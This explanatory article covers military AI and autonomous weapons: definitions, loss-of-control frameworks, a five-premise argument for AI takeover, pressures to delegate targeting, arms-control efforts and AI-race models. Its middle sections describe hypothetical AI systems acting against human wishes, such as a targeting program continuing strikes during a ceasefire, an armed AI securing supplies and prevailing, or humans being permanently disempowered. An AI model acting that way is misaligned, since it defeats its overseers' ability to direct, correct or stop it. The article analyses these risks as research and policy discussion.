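# Military AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Loss of Human Control: Arguments and Objections

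## Autonomous weapons, loss of control and the outline of the argument

Military AI is software, much of it now built with machine learning, that armed forces use to find targets, plan operations, steer vehicles and in some cases fire weapons. Some researchers fear that rivalry will push states to let this software direct so much military force that humans lose control of it, and perhaps of their own future. Critics reply that machines lack the bodies, factories and supplies to win, that armed forces will keep command, or that an AI system would have no reason to fight. Some of the disagreement arises because both sides use the words "autonomous" and "control" loosely.

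### Degrees of human involvement

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which classifies systems by the operator's role rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three categories. In the first, with a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen. An example is a "fire and forget" guided missile, which finds its own way to the chosen target. In the second, with a human "on the loop", the weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on US warships works this way in automatic mode. When its radar detects an incoming missile, the gun fires within seconds,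 and the crew can only stop it.

"Out of the loop" means that humans have no part in the individual attack. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, explains how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It orbits, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy aborts the attack. Humans decided beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how close a match must be, but they did not choose the particular radar it attacks.

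*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that Harpy dates from the late 1980s and behaves predictably. So a fairly simple machine can sit at the far end of the scale, while the most capable AI may not be on it at all. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that the US military was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. It also quoted Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who called such models "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons.

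After years of argument among governments over how to define an autonomous weapon, a UN expert group agreed by consensus on 4 September 2026 on a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. Small changes in wording can greatly change which weapons the definition covers. The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), specified that a weapon stays in the category even if a human has set the parameters of its targets, which keeps Harpy in. A bill in the U.S. Congress joins the three verbs with "or", so a weapon that only identifies targets and leaves the firing to a person would count as autonomous. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari observes that "operating together" could cover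 very loose networks. One sensor spots a candidate, a program elsewhere confirms it and a third machine strikes, and the roles may change in the next attack, so it is not always possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon.

Decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a human who formally decides, make the problem worse. Legally, they differ from autonomous weapons because they inform the choice of target rather than make it. But choosing a target involves many steps. In NATO's targeting cycle, as Sari describes it for the Lieber Institute, staff find candidates, assemble a file on each, test the intelligence, check that the target is lawful, rank what remains, and identify the target again just before the strike. Software could do most of this and leave the last step to an officer. Whether the officer then decides anything depends on how much time there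 is and whether any of the information available comes from a source other than that software.

For this reason, Simmons-Edler and colleagues want advisory systems to receive the same scrutiny as weapons. Their list of fielded systems includes Project Maven, a US program for analysing surveillance data, and Lavender, which the Israeli army has used to mark suspected militants. They add that some loitering munitions can switch between human-authorised and machine-executed attack depending on the mission, so "in the loop" describes the current setting rather than the type of weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and would treat the targeting software itself as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, thinks updating the existing categories would be enough. According to the White House's *Fact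 Sheet* (2026), a June presidential memorandum orders a new version of the directive.

Whichever legal boundary lawyers settle on, an armed force could hand most of its decisions about using force to machines without fielding any weapon that meets the UN definition of an autonomous weapon.

### Having control and losing it

In most writing on AI risk, loss of control means that AI systems act in ways their operators cannot reliably direct, stop or reverse. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who use the phrase seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, no one controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, or a win in a fair lottery, because no one can bring it about reliably.

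On this account, anyone in control needs four things. A government at war, for example, with its army as the instrument, must be able to set and change its goals, which includes calling off a campaign it has started. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs what the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity, of the right kinds and at the right speed, to counter whatever disturbs its plans. Finally, the goals of its parts must fit its own. Control can fail at each point. A headquarters that learns of an engagement only after it is over no longer has a working loop. One that faces a thousand small attacks at once may have a working loop but too little variety. If a targeting program keeps destroying vehicles while the government is trying to arrange a ceasefire, the program's goals no longer fit the government's.

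Control in this sense has levels, and it is always held by someone. An officer can lose control of a drone while the government keeps control of the war. After a coup, the plotters have control and everyone else has lost it. Chin and colleagues also argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Their example is a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where the judges can no longer do their job even though no machine runs the court. The military counterpart would be a war that starts through interactions between machines and leaves both governments in ruins, with nobody in charge.

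The definition is broad. It counts an airline chatbot that granted discounts against company policy as a case of misaligned goals, and the paper acknowledges that loss of control in this sense has been around for a long time. Showing that somebody has lost control therefore does not by itself show that anything terrible has happened. That depends on how severe the loss is and how long it lasts, the two scales that Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025. The narrower, usual meaning is the relevant one in the argument about military AI, but the broader one is a useful check on it, because control over the machines is worth little if the people concerned can no longer get what they wanted the machines for.

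An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Misalignment is one cause of lost control, and a jammed radio link is another. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes. Disempowerment is a broader term, meaning that humans lose the ability to shape their future. This can happen suddenly, or gradually as the economy and the state come to run on AI and stop responding to people. Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, identifies three forms of disempowerment, in which AI systems exercise power over humans, undermine people's power to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many takeover scenarios involve it, but none of these definitions requires it, and Chin and colleagues hold that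 humans can lose much of their control to far less capable systems.

### Four outcomes

People who warn about military AI may have any of four outcomes in mind, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The mildest form of loss of control is an accident with a weapon, which the Pentagon calls an "unintended engagement". *Weapons autonomy*, a Federation of American Scientists note on the 2012 first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, quotes the directive's list of causes: human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. Machine learning adds brittleness, a sharp drop in performance under conditions unlike the training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Such an accident may kill people, but it ends when someone withdraws the weapon,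 and it does not change who holds power.

A war nobody intended is a different kind of event, because it doesn't require any system to have goals of its own. In another of their examples, an armed robot patrolling a tense border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or advises the soldiers to. If machines on the other side respond the same way, the fighting could escalate faster than the humans on both sides can react, creating a "flash war". Each system may be doing roughly what its designers built it to do, and any government that survives the war remains in charge.

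Another outcome is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group of humans seizes power with AI systems that obey it. The more reliably the systems follow orders, the more useful they are to the plotters, whereas the usual worry is that AI systems will disobey. Only the fourth outcome, in which AI systems themselves hold power, is a takeover in the sense above.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects that no single actor intends. The coup is then misuse, the takeover is misalignment, and the unintended war is largely systemic. They discuss autonomous weapons themselves under misuse, which fits the coup but somewhat obscures the other three outcomes. They also sort risks by severity. A catastrophe may affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, but recovery remains possible, whereas an existential disaster is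 one from which humanity cannot recover. Permanent disempowerment by AI and a totalitarian regime that no one can remove are both existential, so a coup is not obviously less bad than a takeover just because it leaves humans in power.

One outcome can also lead to another. A war gives governments a reason to hand more decisions to machines, and a dictator who rules through machines might eventually lose control of them.

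### The argument in five premises

The argument for the fourth outcome, in its military form, runs as follows.

1. Armed forces hand decisions on the use of force to AI systems.
2. Rivalry stops them from taking those decisions back, or from making the systems safe first.
3. At some point the systems act against human wishes.
4. The systems have, or can get, the physical means to prevail.
5. They have no sufficient reason to leave humans in charge.

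The first two premises concern human institutions, and there are already signs of both. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). As for rivalry, the Congressional Research Service reports that senior US defence officials have said the country may be compelled to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, though they have not confirmed that it is building them. In November 2026, opposition from major military powers, including the US and Russia, kept the 128 parties to a UN weapons convention from opening treaty negotiations (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The parties did agree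 to two more years of drafting, without deciding whether the result will be binding. This shows that efforts at restraint are advancing more slowly than procurement, though it falls far short of proving that rivalry rules out restraint.

The weak conclusion, that military AI could bring about a disastrous war, needs only the first three premises. It needs premise 3 only in a weak sense, which a system can meet by misreading a signal, even if it has no goals of its own. Premise 4 adds no further requirement, because armies have already supplied the weapons and a disastrous war needs no winner. The strong conclusion, that humans permanently lose control to AI systems, needs all five premises. It also needs premise 3 in a stronger sense, in which the systems keep acting against human wishes while humans try to correct them. A coup differs from both cases because it needs armed machines and the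 means to prevail, but the machines must not turn against the people giving the orders.

The probability that all five premises hold is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If each of these were 0.8, a number chosen only for illustration, the probability would be about 0.51 for the first three premises together and about 0.33 for all five. Someone can therefore think each step is likely and still think the strong conclusion is probably false. This calculation covers only one route to losing control. Humans might also be disempowered gradually, without any fighting, or permanently lose control after a destructive war that no machine won. An objection that defeats premise 4 or 5 may leave those possibilities open.

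The physical-limits objection rejects premise 4 on the grounds that AI lacks the bodies, factories, energy, materials or time it would need to dominate. Even if the objection is entirely right, it does not weaken the argument about a disastrous war. How much it weakens the strong conclusion depends on what the AI starts with. A program that has escaped onto rented servers has to acquire everything, beginning with money and people willing to act for it. A system that a state has armed starts with weapons, sensors, communications and staff who are used to carrying out its recommendations, so premise 1, if true, partly supports premise 4. But drones need fuel, ammunition, spare parts and mechanics, and the humans who provide these can stop. The armed system has to keep those people supplying it, or last until it can supply itself.

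## Why armed forces hand decisions to machines

The argument's first premise is that armed forces hand decisions on the use of force to AI systems. Officers give up one decision at a time, each for a practical reason, and few of them set out to remove people from war.

### Five pressures

The oldest reason is speed. Warships and air-defence batteries have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, because a crew facing several missiles from different directions cannot respond in time. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that armed forces have seldom used these modes in combat and that there have been accidents. In 2003, for instance, the Patriot air-defence system hit friendly forces. Because each side needs to keep up with its opponent's speed, automation by one country puts pressure on others to automate.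 Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States would respond if a competitor's machines made decisions that were worse but faster.

Armed forces also hand decisions to machines because of jamming, which a quicker or better-trained human can't overcome. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, and if an enemy jams the signal, the pilot can no longer see through the drone's camera or steer it. The attack then fails unless the drone can finish it alone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, says in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that some Ukrainian drones can do this. He says a person designates a soldier or a tank, and the drone keeps chasing that target where jamming prevents a human from staying in the loop.

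Another reason is that there are more drones than pilots. 10,000 drones need 10,000 pilots if each drone has its own, but only 100 people if one person can launch 100 drones with a single instruction. Scharre adds that each extra drone costs money to build and each extra pilot takes time to train, but another copy of the software costs almost nothing. Building in bulk therefore pays off more as engineers put more of the pilot's skill into software. He also expects machines to coordinate in ways people cannot. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one, and a networked swarm would not need that hierarchy.

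A shortage of soldiers is another reason to hand decisions to machines. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, point to falling birth rates and shrinking working-age populations in Russia and China, which will leave both countries with fewer people to recruit. They add a motive specific to authoritarian rulers, who may fear their own troops and would like to depend on fewer of them.

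The last pressure is that losing a drone does less political damage than losing a crew, because there is no family to notify. Scharre observes that a poor pilot can wreck the first 20 drones while learning, but might have died on the first mission in a crewed aircraft. Leaders can therefore approve attacks they would have refused if a crew had been at risk. Scharre does not expect war as a whole to become bloodless. The inventor of the Gatling gun hoped that automating fire would put fewer soldiers on the battlefield, but its successors, the machine guns of the First World War, helped kill soldiers in enormous numbers. The pressure remains even if automation does not make war less deadly overall, because a minister deciding on a raid considers the losses expected that night.

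### One attack, step by step

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy the fuel trucks that supply the enemy's front line. If it sends one drone with a pilot, people make every important decision. If it sends a hundred drones with five operators into a sector full of jammers, the decisions go roughly as follows.

1. Someone must decide whether to attack at all. With a crew at risk, the brigade commander would ask a superior, who might refuse. Since the brigade can afford to lose the drones, a standing order covers the mission and nobody asks.
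2. Someone must search the roads. Each operator now has twenty video feeds and cannot watch them all, so software does the searching and flags what it finds.
3. Someone must establish that a tanker is carrying fuel for tanks and not heating oil for a village. The brigade is short of analysts, so the software's label stands.
4. Someone must approve the strike. The trucks stop for two minutes before they drive under trees, and approval takes five. The commander therefore authorises in advance an attack on anything the software labels a military fuel truck inside a marked area.
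5. Someone must be ready to call it off. In the last kilometre a jammer cuts the link, and the drone flies on towards the truck it has locked on to. If a bus pulls up alongside, no operator will see it.

People still chose the area, the hours and the type of target, which is about as much as the crew of a Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, decides. But nobody in the brigade decided to field a weapon with humans out of the loop, and each omission looks sensible on its own.

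Some of these decisions are safer to hand to machines than others. Scharre thinks software could become better than people at telling whether a man in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake, because engineers can collect thousands of labelled images and measure the error rate. It is much harder to judge whether a man with a rifle is an enemy combatant. In some places civilians carry rifles against bandits, and a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb. Step 3 requires this second kind of judgement, and people stop making it because there are too few staff, not because a machine does it well.

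Armed forces can sometimes solve these problems without autonomy. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable can keep their pilots despite jamming, because they don't rely on a radio signal. A brigade can also hire analysts. But these alternatives require money or time or reduce a drone's range, and a force that is losing has little money, time or range to spare.

### When combat outpaces human thought

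Scharre uses a term from Chinese military scholars, "battlefield singularity", for the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to follow and machines make the decisions in large-scale war. Others call it hyperwar. Automatic missile defence already gives machines control of a small area of combat, and he imagines that control spreading to a whole front, with thousands of drones on each side reacting to one another. He compares the humans to coaches on the sidelines, who could change the general instructions but could not intervene in a play.

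He expects this to take decades. Over the next five to ten years he expects more drones with gradually more autonomy, and a few isolated uses of autonomous weapons. Small swarms, perhaps striking targets that humans have approved, might follow after 15 to 20 years, and something like the battlefield singularity after 30 or 40. He thinks attackers and defenders in cyber operations will have to hand control to machines much sooner, because software moves at the speed of the network. Physical combat will keep some of its old pace. A missile may need 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of salvos might take ten hours, and even a lightning invasion takes days or weeks. AI shortens the time for thinking between these events, when a government might decide to stop.

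His long timetable rests more on how slowly armed forces change than on the technology. The US Air Force and the US Army have flown essentially the same drones, made by the same company. The Air Force, where being a pilot is part of people's identity, put its drone pilots in flight suits in a mock cockpit on the ground. The Army called its people operators, used enlisted soldiers, and adopted automatic take-off and landing earlier. If a service's attachment to pilots can delay an automatic landing system, he has reason to expect swarms to take a while.

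But armed forces change fastest in wartime, because that is when they find out what works, as Scharre himself says. He also admits that AI developments he had expected around 2040 are happening now, and that the pace keeps surprising him. His forecast of 30 to 40 years is best read as applying to armed forces that are mostly at peace.

### What was in use in 2025 and 2026

Scharre estimates that there are tens of thousands of drones at the front in Ukraine. People still fly most of them by remote control, and the drones do not cooperate with one another. Drones that chase a chosen target through jamming are more autonomous. They are still in-the-loop weapons by the US definition because a human selects the individual target, though that person may be unable to change the decision afterwards.

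In the summer of 2026, a Russian drone guided by AI killed three Ukrainian civilians. *The New York Times* reported in August that the drone had been fully autonomous, but Sparrow is not sure it was. Its makers had designed it to recognise propane tanks and crash into them, and its crew had picked a petrol station and fired it in that direction. He compares it with the Harpy and with an American anti-ship missile that, once fired towards a group of ships, picks out the most valuable one by itself. He thought it was new that Russia had used such a drone, that it had killed civilians, and that it ran on a widely available Nvidia chip, which other forces could buy too.

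*Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report in Gulf News, stated that autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread use by mid-November 2026, although analysts noted that Russia had deployed them in Ukraine and the United States in its attacks on Iran. This is close to the first stage of Scharre's forecast.

The larger change has been in software that finds targets for humans to approve. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that US forces had struck as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran. That is one target every 86 seconds. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 167 hours of work a day, which an army could cover with 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. The figure alone therefore does not show that people were merely pressing a button, because it does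 not include how much time each officer had. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, asks what kind of supervision would stop an operator from becoming a "rubber stamp".

### The case for delegating more

Most people who describe these pressures regard them as a danger, but Hill and Gerras think the United States should lead in building "empowered military AI", their term for systems that make lethal decisions independently. They accept that this is frightening, but they think opponents of autonomy confuse the claim that it should not happen with the claim that it will not work.

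Hill and Gerras give three reasons for expecting the practice of handing decisions to machines to work and spread. First, human judgement has biological limits, since people tire, forget and get emotional. People also tend to underrate what an intelligence well above the human range could do, because nobody has met one. Second, in fast, complex operations, commanders who insist on approving everything will fall behind, then take shortcuts that worsen the system's performance. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall allowed that humans could supervise, so long as they did not try to intervene. Third, Russia and China have strong incentives because of their demography, distrust of their troops and fear of an American lead. Hill and Gerras propose testing systems against the best human experts in realistic simulated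 battles, so that the systems earn their authority by winning.

The bottleneck argument is the most persuasive of these because it requires only that the machine act too fast for an officer to correct it in time, not that it have better judgment. It also implies that a supervisor who loses by intervening can watch a screen but lacks a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which Chin and colleagues count among the requirements of control.

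Hill and Gerras's testing proposal is weaker. Scharre warns that nobody knows in peacetime what an enemy will do, and because machine learning is brittle, he expects such systems to be less capable in war than in tests. Hill and Gerras would answer that only good-faith trials can settle the matter, and that it would take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars to conclude that the idea had failed. By that standard, no early failure would count against the idea. Their test also measures only who wins the battle, and a government might reasonably prefer a force that fights somewhat worse but stops when told to.

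Pressure to delegate may be strongest in wars that get less attention. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that do not set great powers directly against each other. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. One of the paper's hypotheses is that such wars make it more likely that someone deploys a misaligned or poorly controllable AI system. A government that is short of time and money may skip safety work that slows a system down. If the war has killed or driven away officials, the government may give their jobs in intelligence, coordination and decision-making to the system, along with the access to information and power that those jobs carry. In the confusion of a war with many human and machine participants, people may also fail to notice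 that the system is misbehaving, or be unable to trace the fault.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and attach no numbers to it. The hypothesis depends on such governments and armed groups obtaining highly capable AI, and on safety measures reducing speed or capability enough to make skipping them worthwhile. Armed forces also value predictable weapons, and the effect could reverse if AI assists officials without replacing them. The chip in the Russian drone shows that the parts for simple autonomy are easy to get. But a machine that looks for propane tanks has no hidden objectives, so the spread of such machines is evidence for more accidents and civilian deaths rather than for the deeper loss of control that the hypothesis concerns.

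### Commanders who want to keep control

An obvious objection is that no commander wants a weapon that might do something unexpected. Scharre's own conversations give this plenty of support. Senior American officers routinely tell him that humans should stay in the loop, though official US policy does not require it. The current and former Chinese officers he has talked to say much the same, although he often hears in Washington that China will automate more readily because its rulers distrust their people. These officers want to adopt AI but doubt its reliability, and they speak of keeping humans "on" or "above" the loop. Their remarks are a reason to be less confident than Hill and Gerras are in predicting Chinese behaviour. Scharre does worry that China's armed forces, feeling behind, might field a drone with a high failure rate because the leadership had ordered it.

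This caution makes military sense. A commander can tell a ship's captain to defend the ship but not to start a war, and trust the captain to interpret the instruction. Scharre is unsure whether AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

Commanders will resist losing control of a war, as the objection shows. They are less likely to resist handing over control in small steps, as in the fuel-truck attack, because each step gains them something and they still feel in charge. Scharre recalls that cavalry officers were unenthusiastic about tanks, and he thinks battlefield results finally settle such disputes. Professional caution can therefore delay delegation for years in peacetime and then give way within months once a war goes badly.

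### Budgets and slow adoption

Scharre also denies that there is an arms race in military AI. Scholars use the term for abnormally high defence spending driven by competition between states. Bloomberg analysed the US defence budget a few years ago and put AI's share at about 1 per cent. Scharre remarks that officials call AI their top priority but spend their money on the F-35 fighter. He thinks armed forces are competing to adopt AI instead. American and Chinese forces can get roughly the same technology, and if the US armed forces are five or ten years behind the leading laboratories in using it, a laboratory's lead of six to twelve months hardly matters.

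In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field vast numbers of cheap drones to counter China. According to Defense One (2026), the programme was struggling by 2025, with no permanent home or steady funding, and late that year the Pentagon dissolved it into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

Then in April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for that office, up from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). This is about 3.6 per cent of a total request of $1.5 trillion, and all spending on drones and defences against them comes to 5 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 1 per cent, because they cover airframes as well as software. An official also told Task & Purpose that the request combines work on unmanned systems from across the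 department, including training and maintenance, so part of the 240-fold increase is bookkeeping. Congress can also cut the request. Even so, its size shows that the Pentagon no longer treats autonomy as a side project.

Spending is a poor measure of how many decisions machines make. By Scharre's own reasoning, software is expensive to write but nearly free to copy. A military could hand most of its targeting to a program that takes up a tiny share of its budget, while still spending far more on the F-35.

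### Whether law and policy can hold the line

US and French rules also limit delegation to machines but leave room for it. US Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack, and the judgement may lie in deciding to switch a system on. The 2023 text requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy defence secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, when the pressures described above are greatest. The executive can rewrite the directive without Congress, and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new version. France goes further on paper by banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it allows "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". A French admiral told AFP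 that the scope of this control varies with the system and the situation.

A supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models but refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human involvement. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the Pentagon demanded that it allow every lawful use, and when the company held out, labelled it a risk to the national-security supply chain. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked the label and related measures. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon could choose another provider but could not punish the company for refusing its terms. On 25 September, in a separate proceeding, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting. The company was considering what to do next, according to *Appeals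 court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The litigation was about how the government may treat a contractor, and neither ruling settled whether a machine may kill without a human decision. Even a complete win for Anthropic would have limited only what its own models do, since the Pentagon could use a competitor that set fewer conditions. The dispute is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants, because a department content to keep a human in every lethal decision would have had little reason to fight over that clause. However, it may have been defending the principle that suppliers do not set military policy.

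A treaty would bind governments. When the UN weapons convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The convention works by consensus, however, so a few opponents were enough to prevent negotiations. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The compromise was two more years of drafting, with the word "elaborate" used because some countries objected to "negotiate", the conference president told AFP, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Rickli complains that the agenda leaves out much of the AI already on the battlefield, above all the software that generates targets.

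Scharre thinks a complete ban is unrealistic because no major military power supports one. He sees more hope for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people rather than tanks, ships or radars. Armed forces need anti-personnel autonomous weapons less, and the moral case against them is clearer, because a soldier can leave a tank to avoid a weapon that targets tanks but has no similar way to avoid one that targets people. The war in Ukraine also complicates this proposal, because both armies use drones against individual soldiers under heavy jamming.

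The most recent promise came from the two leading powers. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that month that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. A week later neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The word "involved" is also weak, because it covers even the brigade commander in the attack on the fuel trucks, who marked out an area and went to bed.

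Even with better wording, neither side could easily check the other's compliance. Scharre points out that inspectors can count missile silos, but the degree of human control depends on software and procedures that no armed force will open to a rival. He adds that a promise can be useful without inspection if each side would think it foolish to break it anyway, but he is thinking mainly of nuclear launch decisions. In a drone attack under jamming, by contrast, the side that keeps its promise loses drones that might have reached their targets, and it cannot tell whether the enemy is keeping the promise too.

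## How rivalry between states weakens safety

An army that keeps its promise when its communications are jammed, without knowing whether the enemy is doing the same, faces what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. Steps that one state takes to protect itself make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind, and everyone may end up less secure. This can happen even if no state wants a war. A country might automate its air defences because it fears a surprise attack, but those defences would also protect it if it attacked first, so its neighbours have to plan for both possibilities.

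The argument's second premise is that rivalry stops armed forces from making machines safe before handing decisions to them, or from taking those decisions back afterward. The security dilemma explains why no state wants to be the only one to take decisions back. It explains less well why a state would neglect safety, since an unsafe system also endangers its owner.

### Trading safety for speed

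*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a small mathematical model of how rivalry could weaken safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

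Suppose two teams are bitter enemies, with e and µ both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54 (0.9 × 0.595). The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until neither can raise its expected payoff by cutting further.

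Cutting precautions by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s times e. With n teams, the cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain and loss balance, at s = µ/(en), which here is 0.5. Disaster then happens half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both took full precautions.

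With µ kept at 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more hostility both make disaster more likely, though extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Surprisingly, knowledge can also raise the risk. A team that knows it is weak has little to compete with except recklessness, and a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025),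 argues that a fast and open race would be more stable than a long period in which governments guess at one another's progress. She is concerned with wars that begin through miscalculation, whereas the model concerns accidents, so openness about who is ahead could make such wars less likely but accidents more likely.

The result depends heavily on µ, which measures how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting. When µ is high, skimping on safety gains little, and at µ = 2 even two bitter enemies who know neither their own capability nor each other's take full precautions. In military AI, skimping probably gains little on some precautions and more on others. Testing a targeting program in the desert as well as in the forest makes it a better weapon, and an army that skips the test may lose a battle as a result. A pause for human approval, or a reliable way to call off an attack, slows the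 weapon and gives no advantage in battle. Rivalry should therefore weaken safeguards that keep humans in control more than it weakens ordinary reliability.

### When disaster costs more than defeat

Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, so a rival's success can be as bad as disaster but never worse. A government that takes human extinction seriously would consider it far worse than coming second. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states each choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which removes the risk. They measure the harm from catastrophe, C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

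Suppose the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and there is moderate uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take (0.2 on the paper's scale). Racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent. Under the paper's formulas, both states race if C is below about 0.76. Between 0.76 and 2.17, each prefers to do whatever the other does. Above 2.17, each pauses regardless of what the other does. Halving the uncertainty moves the two boundaries to about 1.6 and 8.9, because a sprint then decides the outcome more reliably. When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other risks racing to overtake it.

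Whether self-interest favours racing therefore depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues believe that leaders' estimates of the harm are rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes that followed the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. These are evidence of concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still race.

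### Three dangers of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an AI race between the United States and China would be dangerous because one country might overtake the other, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of the AI.

Politicians talk most about the risk of being overtaken by a rival. At most one country can win the race, and it may not be the one that started it. The race also makes war more likely, partly because AI systems are hard to count, so two governments may each believe they would win a war. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. A government that expects its rival to pull decisively ahead might attack while it still can. The United States and China might fight over Taiwan even without an AI race, and the island also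 produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

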